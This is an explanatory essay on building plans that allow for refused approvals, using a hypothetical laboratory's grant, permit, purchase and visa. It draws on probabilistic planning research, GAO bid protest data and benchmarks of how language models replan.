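The State Department's refusal rates by nationality don't separate first-time applicants from repeat applicants, so they can't show how often a second visa application succeeds. As in the example of strong and weak applicants, people whom a consulate has just refused are a weaker group on average than everyone who applied, so the refusal rate for their nationality probably understates their risk. A refusal for weak ties to home depends on facts such as a job or a family, which may not have changed a month later.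 An applicant who has since signed a permanent contract at home has a better reason to reapply than one who has only rewritten the form.

The reason for the refusal also determines how many attempts are left. A traveller refused for weak ties to their home country can keep reapplying, for a new fee each time, and an applicant refused under section 221(g) for missing papers can still correct the application. Applicants who are found to have lied or are banned from entry normally can't try again.

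The job offer may expire before the laboratory's researcher has used every permitted attempt. If the university can hold the post only until October, a right to reapply in November does not help the plan.

### Purchases that reopen

A losing supplier can get a second chance by challenging an award, and the challenge can undo an approval that the buyer and the winner thought was settled. In the United States, companies that lose a bid for a federal contract can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO received 1,587 cases in fiscal 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GAO's FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. It ruled on the merits of 412 and sustained, or agreed with, 43 of them. That 10% rate is the lowest in GAO's annual reports, which go back to fiscal 2001, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO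 Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026).

Yet protesters got some kind of relief in 50% of cases, mostly because agencies chose to correct a possible mistake before GAO ruled. In fiscal 2023 GAO sustained 31% of the protests it ruled on, about three times the latest rate, but the share with some relief was not much higher, at 57%. A supplier who looked only at the 10% would underestimate the value of a protest, but the chance of getting the contract is below 50%, since an agency can reconsider the offers and choose the same winner again.

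Even a successful protest may not reopen the purchase. GAO (2025) describes a competition in which the Air Force told bidders that their satellite terminals must already have a particular certification. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million. The Air Force instead chose iGov Technologies' $180 million offer, although its terminal still needed to be recertified after modification. GAO sustained ATP's protest and recommended that the Air Force either reassess the offers or change the requirements and run the competition again.

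The Air Force declined, citing costs, delay and national security, and agreed to pay only what ATP had spent on the protest. ATP had not filed within five days of its debriefing, the meeting where an agency explains its choice, so the law did not automatically pause the contract. ATP still won its protest, but the missed deadline made the win much less useful, because by the time GAO's recommendation was in dispute, iGov had been working for months and cancelling would have been expensive.

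GAO has 100 days to decide a protest, and it met that deadline in every case in fiscal 2026, according to National Law Review. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, however, it extended deadlines by up to 43 days. Protesting may also become more expensive, because the 2026 defence authorisation act includes financial penalties for some unsuccessful protesters, according to lawyers writing in Washington Technology (*Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows*, 2025). The lawyers doubt that the penalties are needed, since the number of protests had been falling.

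A challenge to the laboratory's own purchase would not go to GAO, which handles federal contracts. But a public university may have to follow similar state rules, so its purchasing office should know whether a losing supplier could challenge the instrument order.

### One more round before 1 September

If a plan has a deadline, n in the formula is the number of rounds that fit before that date, regardless of how many the approver allows. This number differs a great deal among the laboratory's four approvals.

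The building permit leaves the most time for resubmission. At Fairfax's pace, one more round of corrections would delay the end of the building work from late April to late May. The laboratory doesn't order its instrument until May, so the room could well be ready before the instrument arrives. A second extra round would push the finish to late June, which might still be early enough.

The visa leaves much less time to resubmit. If the consulate refuses the researcher at the end of July, only a month remains for a new form, another interview and a decision. The researcher would also need a stronger application than the first. If the university applied in April instead, a refusal in May would leave time for a second attempt, and the university would have to do little more than prepare some paperwork earlier.

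Suppose a losing supplier challenges the purchase order on 15 May under rules like GAO's. A decision could take until 23 August. If the winning supplier can't ship the instrument before then, nine days would be left for delivery and installation, so the laboratory would almost certainly open late even if the challenge failed.

Another round for the grant rules out September. If NIH refuses the application in February, the earliest the laboratory could manage to resubmit is the first of the year's three cycles. NIAID's *Understand Due Dates, Preparation Time & Review Cycles*, an older guide from NIH's institute for infectious diseases, says that applicants who resubmit in that cycle compete for money from the start of the next fiscal year. That year begins in October, when, according to the guide, awards are almost always late. Resubmitting in the June cycle would give the laboratory more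 time to revise but delay the money further.

The university could still decide that a later opening is worthwhile. In the invented example used earlier, the laboratory had a 0.30 chance of the grant and a 19% chance of all four approvals. If the reviewers' comments help and a resubmission has a 0.40 chance, the chance of winning the grant within two rounds is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%. The chance of all four approvals is then 37%, if the other three chances stay the same. If the refusal is mostly a sign of a weak proposal and the second attempt has only a 0.15 chance, the chance of all four is 26%. Under the simple formula, which uses 0.30 in both rounds, it would be 33%.

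## When to prepare for a refusal and when to replan

There is a good case for leaving all these calculations until a refusal arrives. The assistant would write down only the likely path, and the user would ask again if the answer was no. A user who gets every approval never needs the branches but still has to read past them. With five possible outcomes for each of four approvals, the laboratory's plan could end in up to 625 ways. A plan made after a refusal may even be better than a branch written beforehand, because by then the user has the refusal letter and may know the reason. Asking an assistant for a new plan also takes almost no effort.

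Researchers who build planning software have long compared replanning with preparing for failures in advance. The tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, rates plans with branches as "very difficult" to produce. It also lists drawbacks of replanning, including lost opportunities and dead ends.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies plans into three kinds by what they guarantee. The table applies them to the laboratory's building permit.

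| Kind of plan | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one run of outcomes reaches the goal | Submit the drawings, get the permit, fit out the room |
| Strong | Every run of outcomes reaches the goal in a limited number of steps | Submit the drawings; if the city refuses, move into a room that is already fitted out and needs no permit |
| Strong cyclic | The goal stays within reach after every outcome, and retrying gets there eventually | Submit the drawings; if the city returns them, correct and resubmit them until it issues the permit |

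A single-outcome plan is a weak plan, but it may still be likely to succeed, because the definition of "weak" ignores probability. A plan that works 99% of the time is weak if it has no way forward in the other 1%. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* set a stricter test: a plan is safe only if following it from any situation it can lead to could still reach the goal. A plan that has no next step after a visa refusal fails that test.

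Often no strong plan exists. The example in the table has one only because the second room needs nobody's permission. If the goal is for one particular researcher to run the instrument in the United States, there is no strong plan, because nothing the university does can guarantee that the consulate will approve the visa.

A strong cyclic plan is more realistic, but it relies on what planning researchers call the fairness assumption. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) defines this as assuming that all outcomes of an action in a given situation will occur infinitely often. Someone who kept submitting drawings indefinitely would therefore eventually get approval. Fairness in this sense doesn't mean treating applicants justly. The assumption holds, for example, if every submission has the same nonzero chance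 of approval, because the probability of endless refusals is then zero.

#### When retrying stops working

A cap on attempts breaks the fairness assumption, which applies only to a situation that keeps recurring. An applicant with two attempts left is in a different situation from one with a single attempt left, and neither situation recurs. If p is 0.4 and the approver allows two attempts, 36% of applicants are refused twice and cannot continue. The plan therefore contains a short chain of attempts instead of a loop, and the last refusal is a dead end unless the plan includes another route. NIH's limit of one revised version per application has this effect, and so does a deadline, since only so many rounds fit before 1 September.

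Retrying can also fail even when the number of attempts is unlimited. If the building code requires a second exit and the room has only one, the city will reject the laboratory's drawings every time until somebody adds an exit. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) distinguishes environments where outcomes depend on chance from adversarial ones, where a plan has to work whatever the outcomes are. The planner has to treat a refusal based on a fixed rule as if it came from an adversary, even though the reviewer isn't one, because the refusal doesn't depend on chance.

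Most real plans mix approvals that applicants can usefully retry with others that they can't. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) lets the planner state the fairness assumption separately for each action and attach conditions to it. For instance, resubmitting drawings might count as fair only if the laboratory eventually stops changing the design, since a new design in every round could bring new objections forever. The laboratory could mark the permit as fair and the visa as unfair. "Resubmit until approved" would then be an acceptable step for the permit, but the visa would need a different route.

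### How FF-Replan won by assuming success

The best evidence for single-outcome plans comes from a program that used them to win a competition. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

1. Rewrite the problem so that each action has only one outcome. Researchers call this determinization.
2. Use a fast conventional planner, called FF, to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
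3. Carry out the actions until something unexpected happens.
4. Make a new plan from the new situation, using the same rewritten problem.

Submitting the drawings can end in a permit or a refusal. Determinization would replace this action with "submit the drawings and get the permit". If the city then refused, the program would plan again from that point.

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, against entrants most of which did calculate with probabilities. Each planner had 30 runs at each problem. Of 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, FF-Replan solved 12 in all 30 runs and apparently ran out of time on the other two. Accidents in these problems are easy to repair. If a block falls onto the table, the program can pick it up again, and if a truck reaches the wrong city, it can drive on to the right one.

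The program did much worse when an accident could make the goal unreachable. In one problem, putting down a block could set off an explosion that destroyed something the goal required. FF-Replan succeeded in only 3 of 30 runs, although every other entrant failed in all 30. Two problems about flat tyres make a more useful comparison. In the first, a driver with a flat tyre can always call for a spare, at a penalty, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 runs. In the second, the driver can't call for help, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. Only one of the two routes has spares along the way. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 runs, while another entrant reached it in all 30. Yoon and colleagues explain that the winning version was "completely unaware" of dead ends, because determinization had removed them from the problem.

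#### The likely path and the hoped-for path

The advice to write the likely path is also ambiguous. The winning version of FF-Replan planned as if each action always had its most probable outcome. In an air travel problem, each attempt to complete an action had only a small chance of working, so the program treated every attempt as certain to fail. It found no plan and failed in all 30 runs.

A research grant would cause the same problem. If the laboratory has a 30% chance of winning its grant, it will probably be refused, and a plan based on that outcome would never reach the purchase of the instrument. An assistant that writes "secure the grant" has therefore assumed the most helpful outcome, which in this case isn't the most likely one.

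Yoon and colleagues also built a version of FF-Replan that works this way. It splits each action into one action per possible outcome and lets the planner choose among them. "Apply for the grant" becomes "apply and win" and "apply and lose", and the planner picks the winning one. This version solved the travel problem in all 30 runs, and it also beat the official winner of the 2006 competition on that competition's problems. Assuming the hoped-for outcome is therefore a good way to find a path worth trying, even when the odds are poor. But it doesn't protect against dead ends, and on the harder tyre problem this version also succeeded in only 7 of 30 runs.

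Yoon and colleagues thought FF-Replan did so well because most of the competition problems were too forgiving. They didn't conclude from its success that planners can ignore probability, and they hoped their paper would lead someone to build a planner that beat it.

### The climber on the roof

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to identify the problems where replanning loses. Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. The climber can also go down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. (The story in the problem file by Thiébaux and Little gives even odds, but its code uses 40%.)

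A sensible person would call for help, but FF-Replan would have the climber go down alone. Calling for help takes two steps, because the climber must call and then use the ladder. Going down alone takes one step, and its most likely outcome, at 60%, is a safe landing. Determinization keeps only that outcome, so the shorter route looks just as safe as the longer one and the program picks it. The climber still has a 40% chance of dying on that route, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

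A blog post about the paper *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* explains that one kind of determinization does solve this example. It gives each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely outcomes get larger penalties. Calling for help is certain to work, so its penalty is 0, while the penalty for a safe climb is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The planner therefore calls for help.

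Even this method can select the worse plan, because it ranks each plan by its single most probable successful run, which leaves out the value of being able to try again. Suppose the laboratory may apply to only one of two funders. The first has a 50% chance of saying yes and allows one attempt. The second has a 40% chance each time and allows three attempts. The method selects the first funder, since its best run has a probability of 0.5 and the other's has 0.4. But three attempts with the second funder give a 78% chance of at least one yes, if the chance stays at 40% after each refusal.

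According to the blog post, replanning does worse than planning with probabilities only if three conditions hold. There must be more than one route to the goal. The planner must be able to choose between them, rather than have chance decide. One choice must make a dead end less likely than another does, while both still have some chance of reaching the goal. So a dead end is not always worth planning around. If someone can reach the goal only with a particular visa, and every way of applying has the same risk, thinking about a refusal won't change how they pursue that goal, though it might persuade them to choose another.

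The laboratory's researcher faces a choice like the climber's. To start in the summer, the researcher could resign from their present job in April or ask the employer for unpaid leave. Resigning takes one letter, while leave may take weeks of negotiation. Either option lets the researcher join the new laboratory if the consulate issues the visa, but only leave gives them a job to go back to if it refuses. A planner that assumes the visa will be issued has no reason to prefer leave, so it would recommend resigning because that is simpler.

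### A rule for deciding when to prepare

Preparing for a refusal is worthwhile when it saves more, on average, than it costs:

q × (L₀ − L₁) > c

Here q is the chance of a refusal, L₀ is the loss from a refusal without preparation, L₁ is the loss from a refusal with preparation, and c is the cost of preparing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the laboratory could spend $2,000 to train a colleague to run the instrument. If the consulate refused the visa, the delay would cost $60,000 without the training and $10,000 with it. With a 15% chance of refusal, the training saves 0.15 × $50,000, or $7,500 on average, which is more than the $2,000 it costs. It would be worth paying for at any refusal rate above 4%.

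If the user can recover just as well by waiting until the day of the refusal to look for alternatives, L₀ equals L₁. The left side is then zero, so even a high chance of refusal doesn't justify a branch. The laboratory's grant has a 70% chance of refusal, but if the laboratory has spent nothing and has no deadline, it can wait for the reviewers' comments before deciding what to do.

L₀ is larger than L₁ when something that was possible before the refusal is no longer possible, or costs much more. So replanning is enough unless a refusal would leave the user with no workable alternative or come after a costly commitment. Even then, preparation helps only if an earlier step could have avoided or reduced the loss.

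Doing nothing can also be a commitment. If the laboratory doesn't book another department's instrument while hours are still free, there may be none left later. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux list this kind of lost opportunity among the drawbacks of replanning.

Under this rule, the laboratory needs to prepare for only a few refusals. It can wait to replan if the permit or the purchase order is refused. If the city refuses the permit in April, the laboratory can correct the drawings or look for another room, provided that it hasn't signed a building contract. If the purchasing office refuses the order in May, the laboratory can still spend the money on another instrument. It does need to prepare for a visa refusal, which would come in July, after the university has paid for everything else and the researcher has probably resigned. A grant refusal in February is harmless if the laboratory can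 open at any time. If it must open by 1 September, a resubmission would come too late, so the laboratory should consider applying to a second funder before it hears from the first.

The rule also works only if the user notices when the plan has failed. FF-Replan receives an update after every action, but an applicant may hear nothing for months, or misread a request for documents as a final refusal. A single-outcome plan therefore needs a date to check for an answer, even when it needs no branches.

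#### Imagining several futures

A planner who can't put numbers on the losses can still look for damaging commitments by imagining how things might turn out. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues describe a computer version of this in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*. The program randomly generates a set of possible futures, deciding in advance how every action will turn out in each. For each possible next step, it finds the best way to continue in each future and averages the results. If the consulate refused the visa in three of 20 futures, resigning would look fine in 17 but very bad in three, so the average would show the risk that a single-outcome plan leaves out.

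The method can be too optimistic because it plans for each imagined future as if the outcomes were already known. The researchers show how this can cause errors in a shortcut that considers only the first steps of the best plan in each future. Suppose one safe action always leads to the goal in two steps, while three gambles each have a 50% chance of reaching it in one step and otherwise lead to a dead end. In seven out of eight futures, at least one gamble succeeds and beats the safe action because it is quicker. The program could therefore drop the safe action without comparing it properly. A person with three risky options can make the same mistake by reasoning that one of them is bound to work, when they have to choose one without knowing which will.

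### How well language models replan

The case for asking again also depends on whether the assistant can produce a good new plan. Language models have become very good at one kind of planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested models on 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving goods by truck. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the study solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none.

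In all these tasks, each action always has its described effect, so a truck that sets off for London always arrives. The results show that models can find long sequences of steps, some with several hundred actions. But the tasks don't test what a model does when an action might fail, so a model could get full marks with plans that allow for only one outcome per action.

#### Blocking the first route

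*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond when their first approach is blocked. The agents answered 830 questions by calling functions, small programs that look things up in databases, and had to search for the right ones in a library of 4,450. Every question had at least two separate solutions. In the harder condition, the benchmark disabled a function the agent had tried to use and returned an instruction to try a different one, but left another solution available.

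| Model | Correct with no blocked route | Correct with a blocked route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. The most common reason for failure, in 53% to 66% of cases, was that the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 received only the three functions relevant to a question and didn't have to search, blocking a route did little harm. The agents seem to have had more trouble finding an alternative than using one. If the same is true of assistants, a plan that names a fallback, even without details, would make later replanning easier.

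Some agents also failed to recognise when a task had become impossible. When given only useless functions, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, but Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. An assistant that did the same might keep suggesting new applications after the last useful one had failed.

These models are old, and Wang and colleagues left out the newest ones available at the time because of their cost, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would fail to find another route.

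#### Assuming or observing first

Newer models recovered much better in a test in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), though in a simpler world. In one set of 100 tasks, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. In one method, the model guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned whenever a move failed. In the other, it relied only on connections it had already seen and planned just far enough to see more. Some of the models that guessed also received accurate statistics, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time.

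The table averages the results for three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, when they wrote their plans directly.

| Approach | Failed attempts per task | Calls to the model per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, without statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 | 99% |
| Guess, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 | 100% |
| Observe first | 0.04 | 4.37 | 100% |

Observing first removed nearly all the failures. It took about 15% more calls than guessing without statistics, and about 73% more than guessing with them. The pattern was similar in a second set of tasks about moving objects around a house. Qwen's failed attempts fell from 2.67 to 0.14 per task when it observed first, while its calls rose from 3.67 to 5.89. Whether they observed first or guessed, the two models that did the full set solved at least 98% of these tasks when they wrote plans directly.

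Planning theory would predict the near-perfect scores for guessing, because after a failed move in these worlds the model stays where it was, gets an error message and can try again. Like the block-stacking problems that FF-Replan solved easily, the tasks have no dead ends. Huang and colleagues recommend observing first when failures are costly or irreversible, but they didn't test that advice on such tasks. For an approval, observing first would mean waiting for the decision before making a commitment that depends on it.

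Huang and colleagues also report that models treat probabilities "nearly as facts". When models had to describe the building in a formal planning language, which a conventional planner then used to find a route, they often wrote a probable connection into the description as if it were certain. This resembles an assistant reading "85% of applicants get this visa" and writing "get the visa", except that the researchers had told these models to infer whatever was missing and had presented the statistics under the heading "Common Sense Knowledge". Filling a gap with the most probable answer was a reasonable way to follow those instructions. The probabilities did affect the models' output, since the models relied more on connections with higher probabilities.

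When Gemini-3-Flash was given the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task. In some of these cases, it added back a probable connection after seeing that it didn't exist. An assistant that did the same with approvals might keep planning around a visa after the user had reported a refusal, because most applicants get the visa.

The researchers also tried a compromise in which the model guessed at first, then switched to observed facts after a certain number of failures. With statistics, this cut failed attempts to about 1.05 per task and needed 2.87 calls. It works well where failures do little harm. But the model switches only after it has failed, which would be too late for the climber on the roof.

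## How to write outcomes and fallback paths into a plan

A useful fallback entry names the alternative and gives a date for starting it. The person who has to act on a refusal may be reading the plan months after it was written, or may not have written it. An entry like "If the consulate says no, consider alternatives" leaves them to find an alternative, which is the hard part.

### What to record for each approval

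A planner should record six things about an approval step. The table shows them for the researcher's visa, with invented dates and an invented probability.

| Item | Entry for the visa |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The US consulate in the researcher's country |
| Possible outcomes | Visa issued; request for papers; further government checks; refusal; no answer by 21 July |
| Chance of a yes by the trigger date | 85%, followed by the source and its date |
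| Next step for each outcome | Issued: book travel. Papers requested: send them within a week. Further checks: wait until 21 July. Refusal or no answer: start the fallback |
| Date that triggers the fallback | 21 July |
| Commitments to hold back | Resigning, buying flights, giving up a flat |

A plan should name the person or office that makes the decision, so that readers don't mistake encouragement for approval. If the grant entry names the officer who can commit the funder's money, the team is less likely to start hiring because a programme officer without that authority sounded pleased.

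An estimated chance of approval needs a source and a date because approval rates can change a lot within a year. An entry for a grant might read "30%, from NIH's fiscal 2025 figures for early-stage investigators whose application a panel discussed". Anyone who reads the plan a year later then knows which figure to update. If only rough evidence exists, the planner can give a range.

The planner sets the trigger date by counting back from the goal. If a remote start takes six weeks to arrange, the laboratory must begin arranging it by 21 July to open on 1 September. It should start the fallback that day whether the consulate has refused or not answered, because a refusal letter may never come.

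Someone also has to monitor the application while it is pending. In its guide to project schedules, GAO advises planners to enter a wait, such as a document review, as a task that someone can monitor, rather than leave an empty gap between two tasks. For the visa, the university could ask an administrator to check the application's status every two weeks.

Waiting for approval before making a commitment can delay the plan. If the researcher must give three months' notice and resigns only when the visa arrives in July, they can't start until October. The entry should therefore include a safer way to keep the date, such as asking in April for unpaid leave from September.

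The plan also needs to state the fallback path's first action and who takes it, its cost, how much of the original goal it would achieve, and anything the laboratory must do now to keep the option open. The fallback may itself require approval. For example, the researcher might need the university's permission to start remotely from abroad. If nobody asks for that permission until July, the fallback will also depend on an undecided application.

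Approval can also come after the fallback has begun. If the visa arrives on 10 August, the researcher could still travel. But if the permit arrives after the laboratory has settled into a borrowed room, moving again might not be worthwhile, so the planner should decide in advance when to drop the original application.

### Tables, trees and networks

Planners can set out the branches in several ways, which suit different problems.

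| Form | What it contains | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then table | One row for each outcome and its next step | A few approvals with separate responses | Gives no overall chance or finish date |
| Decision tree | Choices and chance outcomes in order, through to every ending | An early choice that affects what a refusal would cost | Grows very quickly |
| Network with loops (GERT) | Steps joined by arrows, some of which lead back to earlier steps | Applications that go back and forth for correction | Usually assumes the same chance in every round |
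| Schedule with a probabilistic branch | Dated tasks, some of which happen only in a share of simulated runs | Forecasting a finish date | Needs software and estimated durations |

An if-then table is the best default for a plan that an assistant writes in a chat. With four approvals and five possible outcomes for each, the table needs at most 20 rows, while a full decision tree could have 625 endings. The table is shorter because it lists each approval once, while the tree repeats the later approvals on every earlier branch. This works only if the response to one outcome doesn't depend on the outcomes of the other approvals. If the borrowed room were too small for the rented instrument, the table would need an extra row for the case where both the permit and the purchase fail.

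A decision tree is more useful when the planner has a choice to make before the answers arrive. Squares usually mark choices and circles mark chance outcomes. In January, the laboratory could draw a tree to decide whether to apply for a small internal award as well as the outside grant. The lab would assign a value to each ending and work backwards, taking the average at each circle and the better option at each square.

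GERT (Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique) gives each arrow in a project network a probability and a duration, and allows arrows to loop back to earlier steps. In an ordinary project network, there are no loops and every task happens once. For a building permit, one arrow would lead from review to approval and another back through corrections to review. At the City of Fairfax's averages for commercial alterations, the drawings would go round the loop 1.29 times, which adds about five weeks. If the approver allows only two attempts, the planner has to draw each one separately, because a loop doesn't limit the number of attempts. In a written plan, a loop can be a single line, such as "Correct and resubmit until 1 June."

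### A finish date with two peaks

A schedule with a probabilistic branch contains tasks that happen only if something goes wrong. GAO's *Probabilistic Branching*, a page from its schedule guide, gives the example of a new house that the owner inspects before moving in. In 70% of cases the builder fixes any faults within a working week. In the other 30%, the owner and builder argue for 15 working days and then spend another 30 in mediation. These 45 days replace the five for repairs, so the owner moves in 40 working days late.

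Software runs the schedule thousands of times. In each run, it picks a duration for every task from a range and randomly includes or leaves out the dispute. A chart of the finish dates has one peak for the runs without the dispute and a later one for the runs with it. The owner can choose a date based on how sure they want to be. In this example, the house is ready by 15 April in 80% of runs.

If the chance of no dispute is 70%, the 70% confidence date falls roughly in the gap between the two peaks, so a small change in the estimated chance of a dispute could move that date by weeks. Someone who wants a safe date should choose one well into the second peak or reduce the risk of a dispute.

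*Managing Schedule Risk Expectations During Program Execution* (Malone, 2023) shows how much leaving out a failure path can affect a forecast finish date. Its example is a 46-day equipment test project, due to finish on 29 August 2022 if the equipment passes the first time. Malone first let each task run up to 10% shorter or 30% longer than planned, which moved the average finish to 2 September. He then added a 50% chance that the test would fail and, if it did, tasks to find the cause, fix it and test again. The average finish moved to 19 September, with an 80% chance of finishing by 4 October.

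If the half of the runs without a failure still finished around 2 September on average, the other half must have averaged about 6 October. The overall average of 19 September falls between the two peaks, on a date when the project is unlikely to finish. Approvals can cause the same problem. If the laboratory has an 85% chance of opening on 1 September and a 15% chance of opening four months later, its average delay is about 18 days, although the actual delay would be either zero or four months.

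Malone's example also shows why extra time can't replace a fallback. A failed test creates new work, and letting scheduled tasks run longer doesn't add that work to the plan.

The 50% was a placeholder for a test with no track record, so Malone's dates illustrate the method and are not evidence of how often projects slip. Branches mattered less in a larger example in Malone's slides. Eight risks, such as changing requirements or rising parts prices, moved the average finish from 4 September 2026 to 5 January 2027, and adding branches delayed it by only one more month.

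The people carrying out a plan need instructions, which the branch probabilities used in a simulation don't provide. GAO describes a second kind of branch, called conditional, that follows an "if…then…else" rule, such as "If there is no visa by 21 July, start remotely; otherwise book travel."

### The laboratory plan, rewritten

In the new plan, the target opening date is still 1 September, but the university now applies for the visa in April. All the dates and chances are invented. The chances of approval are the same as before, and each fallback's chance is the chance that it works if the approval fails.

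| Approval and approver | Chance of approval | Trigger date | Fallback and its chance of working | Hold back until the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, outside funder | 0.30 | 1 March | Smaller internal award, with an application in January (0.5) | Hiring and spending |
| Permit, city building department | 0.80 | 1 June | Borrowed room that needs no building work (0.7) | Signing the building contract |
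| Purchase, purchasing office | 0.95 | 15 June | Rented instrument (0.8) | Paying a deposit |
| Visa, US consulate | 0.85 | 21 July | Remote start, with a colleague running the instrument (0.9) | Resigning and booking flights |

Before each trigger date, the laboratory answers any request for more information. It corrects drawings the city returns, gets another quote if the purchasing office wants one, and sends the consulate any missing papers. If the funder offers less money, the head of the laboratory checks whether the reduced amount still covers the instrument before accepting.

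Suppose first that the laboratory has won the grant. Without fallbacks, its chance of getting the other three approvals is 65%. With a fallback, the chance of having each part in place is

chance of approval + chance of no approval × chance that the fallback works

- Room: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.94
- Instrument: 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99
- Researcher: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.985

Multiplying the three gives 0.92, so the fallbacks raise the chance of opening from 65% to 92%.

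Before the grant decision, the three fallbacks help much less, raising the chance of opening only from 19% to 27%, because the laboratory still has a 70% chance of not getting the grant. If it can also fall back on the internal award, its chance of getting money rises to 65% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) and its chance of opening rises to 60%.

#### Where the first fallback should go

The next table shows the chance of opening if the laboratory prepares only one fallback.

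| Only fallback | Chance of opening |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Rented instrument | 20% |
| Remote start | 22% |
| Borrowed room | 23% |
| Internal award | 42% |

A fallback with chance f, for an approval with chance p, multiplies the whole plan's chance by

1 + f × (1 − p) / p

The last part of this formula is large when p is small, so the least likely approval should usually get a fallback first. The multiplier is 2.17 for the grant but only 1.04 for the purchase, even though the purchase's fallback, a rented instrument, is more likely to work than the grant's fallback, an internal award.

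The exception is an unlikely approval with no good alternative. If the internal award had only a 5% chance, it would help less than the borrowed room. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* applies similar logic to delays. In a study of a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas, GAO measured how much each risk affected the finish date, so that managers could first address the risks that would cause the longest delays.

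#### A yes to something smaller

The 60% is the chance of opening in some form. The chance of opening as originally planned is still 19%, and the other 40 or so percentage points are the chance of opening with at least one substitute. If the university valued an opening with substitutes half as much as the original, the new plan would be worth about as much as a 39% chance of the original.

Someone must decide in advance which substitutes are acceptable. For example, a borrowed room may vibrate too much for a sensitive instrument, and a remote start would defeat the purpose if the researcher's main job is to train students in person.

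A smaller result at one step can also limit the options at later steps. The 60% chance of opening assumes that the internal award can buy a cheaper instrument. If it could pay only for a rental, the plan could no longer try a purchase first when the grant was refused, and the chance would fall to 53%. A refused grant may also make the internal award less likely. If the internal committee's chance of saying yes after a refusal was 0.3 instead of 0.5, the chance of opening would be 47%.

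### How to stop the branches multiplying

A plan that covered everything would be too long to use. Two recent designs for AI agents limit the number of branches or problems. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), on agents that act in a physical or simulated space, uses a prompt to turn a model's uncertain assumptions into a tree of true and false branches, at most three levels deep. The model expands the most uncertain assumption first and then considers the effect on the goal. *PreFlect* (2026) has a model criticise its plan before carrying it out and flag at most two critical errors.

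A cap is sensible, but ranking approvals by uncertainty first would work badly. An approval with a 10% chance is less uncertain than one with a 50% chance, because a refusal is easy to predict, yet it needs a fallback more. The harm a refusal would do also matters. The permit is slightly less certain than the visa, but a late visa refusal could do far more damage.

This pruning rule takes both into account:

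1. Combine outcomes that have the same next step. A refusal and no answer by the trigger date can share a line.
2. Remove any branch where making a new plan after the refusal would work just as well.
3. Rank the remaining branches by the chance of refusal multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid, and write out the top two or three.
4. Give each fallback its first action and a date, but no fallback of its own unless its failure would be a dead end.
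5. Cover the rest with one line, such as "If anything else is refused, make no new commitments and ask for a new plan."

Under this rule, the laboratory plan needs full entries only for the grant and the visa. The borrowed room and the rented instrument can each have a few words, provided both will still be available in June. The rule doesn't give a number that suits everyone, and neither design includes evidence that its cap is the best.

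Users may still find this too long. One of Wang and Liu's participants, who wanted help with anxiety, said, "Too detailed plans make me anxious." Another sometimes wanted to cut a plan to two steps. The Planorama users also tended to prefer shorter plans. But Wang and Liu found that preferences depended on the task. People planning a trip or an event, with fixed dates and bookings, wanted specific plans they could carry out. An application with a deadline is more like a trip than a weight-loss programme, so applicants may want specific plans too.

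A fallback also needn't take much space. The original plan's fourth line had 15 words: "By July, obtain the researcher's visa and book travel, ready to open on 1 September." A version with a fallback has 24: "Apply for the visa in April and ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning. If there is no visa by 21 July, start remotely." An assistant can put this line in the main plan and give the chances and other details to anyone who asks.

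### Numbers that look too exact

A chance of 0.85 looks like a measurement even when it is a guess, and multiplying several guesses gives a result that looks even more exact. It is therefore better to round the answer and use ranges. The laboratory can still decide what to do first without knowing the exact odds. If the grant's chance is between 0.2 and 0.4, the original plan's chance of success is between 13% and 26%, and the grant is the least likely approval throughout that range. The internal award also remains the best first fallback if its chance is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

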